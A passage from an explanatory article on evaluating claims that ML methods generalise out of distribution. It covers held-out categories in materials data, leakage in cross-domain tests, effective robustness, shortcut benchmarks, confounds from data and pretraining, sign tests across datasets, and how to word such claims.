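The leak may also extend to the outside dataset. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a model scores higher on outside data, because the cause could be leakage or an unrepresentative dataset. Even when removing known duplicates doesn't change the score, as with the brain scans, the model may still be relying on patients who appear in both datasets or on traces of where the data came from. Testers need to check for overlap whether or not the score falls.

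## Judging a claimed out-of-distribution gain

Papers that introduce a new method often report that it beats older ones on outside data and conclude that it generalises better. The higher score can have other explanations. The test data may resemble the training data, the new method may be more accurate everywhere, or the older methods may have had less data or tuning. Readers can often check for these in the paper's data description and results tables.

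### Held-out categories that are not new to the model

Researchers often create an out-of-distribution test by leaving one category out of training. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 such tests from three materials databases. One test held out every material containing magnesium, and another held out every material with a cubic crystal structure. They trained models on the remaining materials and mainly tested predictions of formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements.

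Most of the tests were easy. With one element held out at a time from a database of 146,000 materials, ALIGNN, a neural network, reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. XGBoost, a much simpler model built from decision trees, did so for 68%. Holding out a type of crystal symmetry was easier still, because a slight distortion can move a crystal into another symmetry class. Removing all the cubic crystals therefore leaves many that are almost cubic.

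One materials study distinguishes two meanings of "out-of-distribution". A test set is statistically out-of-distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training data. It is representationally out-of-distribution if its entries lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the space of the model's input variables or internal features. To check for the second kind, the study projected the materials onto a two-dimensional map, estimated the density of training materials around each test material, and counted test materials in sparse areas as outside the training region.

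| Held out | Share of test materials outside the training region |
|---|---|
| Materials with any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 7% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 8% |
| Materials containing magnesium | 24% |
| Materials containing oxygen | 87% |
| Materials containing hydrogen | 87% |

Another group had described successful prediction for materials with five or more elements as an ability that emerges in large models. By this measure, the test mostly required interpolation, and ALIGNN's error on it was lower than on ordinary held-out data. For oxygen, R² was close to 0 outside the training region but above 0.9 for the few materials inside it.

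Conclusions from the easy tests about training data and model rankings did not hold for the hard ones. More training data usually reduced the error on materials inside the region covered by that data. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of hydrogen-free training materials from 10,000 to a million, the error on materials with hydrogen rose fivefold. A random forest was among the weakest models on a random split but came first or second on the tests for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

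Whether a category is new also depends on how the model represents it. ALIGNN and the tree-based models describe an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, so an element missing from training can still resemble elements that were included. A language model that read text descriptions of the materials was not given these properties. It did well on a random split but was the worst model on most of the held-out elements.

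The density map is only a rough guide, because a two-dimensional projection discards information and some materials in sparse areas were easy to predict. Nearest-neighbour similarity and a simple baseline, such as the lookup program used on PDBbind, are also useful checks.

### A cross-domain test with target data in training

Sometimes the training data includes part of the supposedly new domain. In *KEPLA*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) present a model that predicts how tightly a protein and a ligand bind from their structures and known facts about both. For what they call cross-domain evaluation, they grouped similar proteins and similar ligands into clusters, assigned 60% of the clusters of each kind to a source domain, and used the rest to form a target domain.

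This division would have made a demanding test if the paper had used only the source data for training and the target data for testing. Instead, it used all the source data and 80% of the target data for training and validation, and the remaining 20% of the target for testing. The training data could therefore include close relatives of a test complex, and perhaps the same protein. The paper does not mention withholding the binding strengths of the 80%. Even if training used only the inputs from that portion, this would be domain adaptation, in which developers adjust a model to a target they already have data from, so the test would not show how the model performs on an unseen domain.

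The models did worse on the cross-domain test than on the paper's in-domain test, but a test can be harder without being out-of-distribution. KEPLA's error was also lower than that of an earlier model, DrugBAN, by about the same proportion on both tests, 12.2% on the cross-domain test and 12.8% on the in-domain test (1.202 compared with 1.378). Its relative advantage in correlation was larger on the cross-domain test, at 8.4% compared with 5.6%.

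Liu and colleagues also ran two stricter tests. In one, they held out proteins and ligands at random, so identical ones could not appear in both the training and test data, but similar ones could. In the other, they tested on the separately compiled Astex set, after removing complexes with the same database identifier from the training data. On Astex, KEPLA's error was 1.265, compared with 1.292 for the next best model. The gap is about the size of the standard deviation between training runs, and the set has at most 85 complexes. KEPLA looks more accurate, but there is little evidence that it generalises better to new domains.

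### Accuracy on the line

If a method improves accuracy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, it may do no better out of distribution than other models with the same in-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets, including variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images and wildlife photographs. When out-of-distribution accuracy was plotted against in-distribution accuracy, the models fell close to a line across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training.

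The line gives readers a baseline for judging a new method. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues call the distance above it effective robustness:

effective robustness = A_out − β(A_in)

Here A_in and A_out are the method's inside and outside accuracy, and β(A_in) is the outside accuracy that ordinary models with the same inside accuracy usually reach.

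Suppose that out-of-distribution accuracy normally rises by 1.2 points for each point of in-distribution accuracy, and that a new method gains 3 points in-distribution and 4 points out-of-distribution.

| | Inside accuracy | Outside accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Expected for an ordinary model at 83% inside | 83.0% | 63.6% |
| New method | 83.0% | 64.0% |

The inside improvement accounts for 3.6 of the 4 points, leaving an effective robustness of 0.4 points. With 10,000 outside test entries, an accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. The method is still worth using for its accuracy, which is higher on both datasets, but the paper should not credit it with a special ability to handle distribution shift.

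A method can also have positive effective robustness while reducing accuracy both in and out of distribution. If it loses 2 points in distribution and 1 point out of distribution, where the line predicts a loss of 2.4, its effective robustness is 1.4 points. Papers should therefore report both accuracies alongside effective robustness.

The line has to be fitted to the results of many ordinary models tested on the same two datasets, because a single baseline gives only one point, which doesn't determine a line. Researchers usually fit the line after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, because a line fitted to the raw percentages could predict an accuracy above 100%. Some datasets have no useful line. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

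The size of a model's effective robustness does not indicate its cause. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was about 36 points above the level expected from its accuracy on photographs, but its pretraining data contained many sketches, which may explain the gain.

### Benchmarks that leave shortcuts intact

Accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that are more accurate on the original test data are also more accurate on outside data, may not show that the models avoid harmful shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault, because their outside data do not include the kind of change that would make a shortcut harmful. With such a change, some of the most accurate models might do badly if they relied on shortcuts.

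A model can do better than another on a second dataset because it relies on a shortcut that also works there. Suppose one model examines the lungs and correctly identifies whether they have collapsed in 75% of cases, while another looks only for a chest drain, which is used to treat a collapsed lung, and is right in 90%. If doctors at a second hospital also use drains, the second model might score 85% there and still beat the first. But at a clinic where half of the patients have a collapsed lung and nobody has been treated yet, the drain model would call everyone healthy. It would be right only 50% of the time, revealing the shortcut that the data from the two hospitals would not.

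The paper derives conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on such features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. In its audit, most leading benchmarks still showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's article on the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), recommends choosing benchmarks that don't show it and treating averages across datasets with caution.

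Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for failures hidden within existing benchmarks in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of those examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They used some of the models to find the subset and others to test it.

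For chest X-rays, the correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 out-of-distribution images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets. It was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The correlation was also negative when the models used to find the subset and those used to test it came from different architecture families, although its strength changed.

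The procedure deliberately searched for this pattern, so the evidence needs careful reading. Tests on other models show that the reversal also occurs in models not used in the search. But those tests used the same images, so they do not show that the same share of new patients would be affected. The subset contains 77% of the images, so if accuracy on it falls by one point, accuracy on the other 23% must rise by more than 3.3 points for the overall score to improve. The subsets varied greatly in size. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest clearly reversed subset had only 250 of the 3,929 outside images.

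Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the alternative view that a correlation is not spurious if it holds in aggregate. A hospital might accept this view if it cares only about average accuracy, but not if the model fails one group of patients. In their chest X-ray subset, 68% of patients had certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% overall.

Researchers are having the same debate about language models. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that tests on outside datasets capture real failures. They compare scores on those datasets with question-answering models' reliance on known shortcuts.

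If models' accuracy on the outside dataset is linearly correlated with their accuracy on the original test set, the benchmark can still support a claim about the shift it contains, such as new cameras or new photographers. However, it is weak evidence that a method avoids shortcuts. The lack of a correlation doesn't make a benchmark a good test for shortcuts either, because badly wrong labels in the outside dataset could also break the correlation. A good shortcut test needs a known clue whose relation to the label changes between training and testing.

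### Ordinary training as a rival

The usual baseline in domain generalisation is ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, which pools the training datasets and minimises the average error. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for comparing methods under the same conditions on seven datasets. In its experiments, carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best specialised methods.

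They also argued that a method is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its settings. Someone who wants to use a model on an unseen domain has no labels from that domain to tune it with. DomainBed compares three ways to choose:

- by the score on held-out data from the training domains
- by leaving out each training domain in turn
- by the score on the test domain itself

Choosing a method's settings using labels that the user would not have can only indicate how well the method might do with ideal settings. If a paper's own method is tuned this way but its rivals use default settings, the reported gain may come entirely from tuning. Reporting the best of 12 configurations has the same problem.

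Later evidence is more mixed than the DomainBed result. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) still held that no algorithm had substantially improved on ordinary training. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight specialised methods for data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, gave every method the same search over settings, and chose the settings using only the training domains. The table shows average accuracy on unseen domains for ordinary training and three of the methods, with video and sound as the inputs for the two action datasets.

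| Method | EPIC-Kitchens (actions) | HAC (actions) | HUST (motor faults) | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.8% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| MOOSA | 63.8% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| MBCD | 64.9% | 70.2% | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| GMP | 62.6% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 62.4% |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal, which is accurate for the sentiment results but not for motor faults, where MOOSA leads by 8.3 points. Their finding that rankings vary between tasks is better supported. MBCD did best on EPIC-Kitchens and worst on motor faults, so testing it only on EPIC-Kitchens would have given a misleading impression.

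Specialised methods can show much larger gains on benchmarks built around a shortcut. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracy gains over ordinary training of 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, and 49.5% on CelebA, a set of faces in which hair colour and sex are correlated. These results fit the argument that common benchmarks are easy for ordinary training. However, the method uses a small amount of unlabelled data from the target domain, which ordinary training does not. Several other methods designed to use such data did worse than ordinary training on the same benchmarks, so access to the data does not guarantee a gain.

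### Data, pretraining or method

Researchers often introduce a new method together with new training data. To find out which one helped, they can train each method, old and new, on each dataset, old and new. The figures in this invented example are accuracies on the same outside test set.

| | Old training data | New training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60% | 66% |
| New method | 61% | 67% |

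The new data adds 6 points and the new method adds only 1. A paper that compared its own 67% with the published 60% might attribute all 7 points to the method.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *NMRTrans* how to check whether a gain comes from a new model or from new training data. Their model works out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, a set of measured peaks. They collected a large set of real spectra from published papers and retrained two earlier models on it from scratch. NMRTrans identified 42.8% of test molecules with its first guess, compared with 37.3% for the better of the earlier models. All three models had the same training data, so the new data cannot explain the 5.5-point difference.

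The researchers also changed the design one part at a time. A standard network that treated the peaks as an ordered list got 27.3% right, and removing the order raised this to 33.4%. The comparison does not measure how much the real spectra helped, because every retrained model used them. The researchers could measure that by training NMRTrans on simulated spectra and testing it on real ones.

These scores come from a random split, but Yang and colleagues also tested NMRTrans on two external datasets and plotted each external molecule's similarity to its nearest training molecule. NMRTrans beat the earlier model there too. The result supports a claim of better accuracy on both the random split and the external datasets, but not one of greater robustness, because one comparison model is not enough to fit a line relating internal to external accuracy.

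Pretraining needs to be controlled in the same way as training data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights. If a new method starts from CLIP and the baseline from a network trained on ImageNet, the difference in their results may come from CLIP's pretraining data, so both should start from the same weights.

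### Five wins out of five

A method may outperform others on one outside dataset because of something peculiar to that dataset. Corsi, Anthon and Gorodkin (2023), in *Letter to the editor*, call for external, independent datasets to corroborate claimed improvements. For a general claim about a method, each dataset counts as one piece of evidence, however many entries it has.

The sign test shows how little a few datasets can establish. If two methods were equally good and never tied, each would have a one-half chance of winning on any given dataset. The chance that one or the other wins on all five datasets is

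*p* = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

In a two-sided sign test across datasets, five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.063, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Six out of six give 0.031, seven out of eight give 0.070, and nine out of ten give 0.021. Adding test images or random seeds makes the result on each dataset more certain, but it doesn't increase the number of datasets.

The test does not account for the size of each win, so it should not be the only criterion. Five gains of 8 points are more persuasive than five gains of 0.2. The test also assumes that the datasets are independent. In the multimodal benchmark, MOOSA had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons that trained on several domains, which would give a *p* of 0.002. But eight of the ten used different combinations of video, sound and motion from the same two action datasets. Counting each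 action dataset once leaves four wins out of four, and a *p* of 0.125.

MOOSA was also one of eight specialised methods. If none of them were better than ordinary training and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would beat it on all four would be 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40%. Two others, CMRF and JAT, also beat it on all four, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But all three were compared with the same scores for ordinary training, so they would all have benefited if those scores were low by chance.

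Similar entries can also affect the number of benchmarks a method wins. A method may win on several because the training data contains entries similar to those in each, then lose its lead when retrained without them, as Pafnucy did on CleanSplit.

### Stating the size of the shift

A method may help under a large shift and make no difference under a small one. *Sample-Efficient Adaptation of Drug-Response Models to Patient Tumors* (Jimenez Cortes, Lalanda and Vega, 2026) tested a method that first learns general features of cells and drugs without drug-response labels, then learns to predict drug response in cancer cell lines, and finally adapts to patients using a few labelled cases. The baseline had the same architecture but learned the features and the predictions together.

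To measure the shift, the researchers calculated the distance between the centres of the datasets, in units that reflect the spread of the data.

| Test data | Distance from training data | Labelled cases from the target | Advantage of the staged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCLE, another cell-line dataset | 0.597 | None | None |
| Patient tumours | 18.8 | None | Both methods were weak |
| Patient tumours | 18.8 | A small number, such as 20 | Clear |

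The staged method also had no consistent advantage on new cell lines or new drugs from the original databases. A paper could have reported only the CCLE result and concluded that the extra stage was useless, or reported only the adapted patient model and claimed better generalisation without mentioning that the gain depended on labelled patients.

The study does not prove that the larger shift caused the advantage, because both the distance and the use of labelled target cases changed between the CCLE test and the successful patient test. Adapting both models to a few labelled CCLE cases would help separate the two effects. The distance is also approximate. The patient data lacked the mutation measurements available for cell lines, and the researchers replaced missing values with zeros, so part of the 18.8 distance may reflect missing data rather than biology. They also compared the method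 with only one baseline, to isolate the effect of training in stages.

Papers should name the kind of shift as well as its size. *ODP-Bench* tested ten ways to predict a model's out-of-distribution accuracy from unlabelled data, using 29 datasets. Most worked well for artificial corruptions, such as added blur, but generally failed for natural shifts. Yu and colleagues note that earlier studies had most often used artificial corruptions. A method that does best on blurred images may have no advantage on images from a new hospital.

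### Wording the claim

The wording of a claim should match what the test changed and what the developers had access to.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A higher score on held-out data from the training source | "More accurate on new cases from this source" |
| A held-out category that lies mostly within the training region | "Works on this category when similar cases are in the training data" |
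| Training that used data from the target domain | "Adapts to this domain", with the number of cases used and whether they had labels |
| A higher outside score that inside accuracy can explain | "More accurate on both datasets" |
| An outside score clearly above a well-fitted line, on one dataset | "More accurate on this dataset than its inside accuracy predicts" |
| A smaller loss when a known clue stops predicting the label | "Relies less on this clue" |
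| Consistent gains on several independent datasets, with the same data, pretraining and tuning for every method | "Generalises better under shifts of this kind and size" |

The drug-response paper could fairly claim that, after adaptation to a few labelled patients, the staged model predicted drug response in patient tumours better than a matched model trained in one stage. It could add that the staged model had no advantage on another cell-line dataset and that, without adaptation, neither model worked well on patients.
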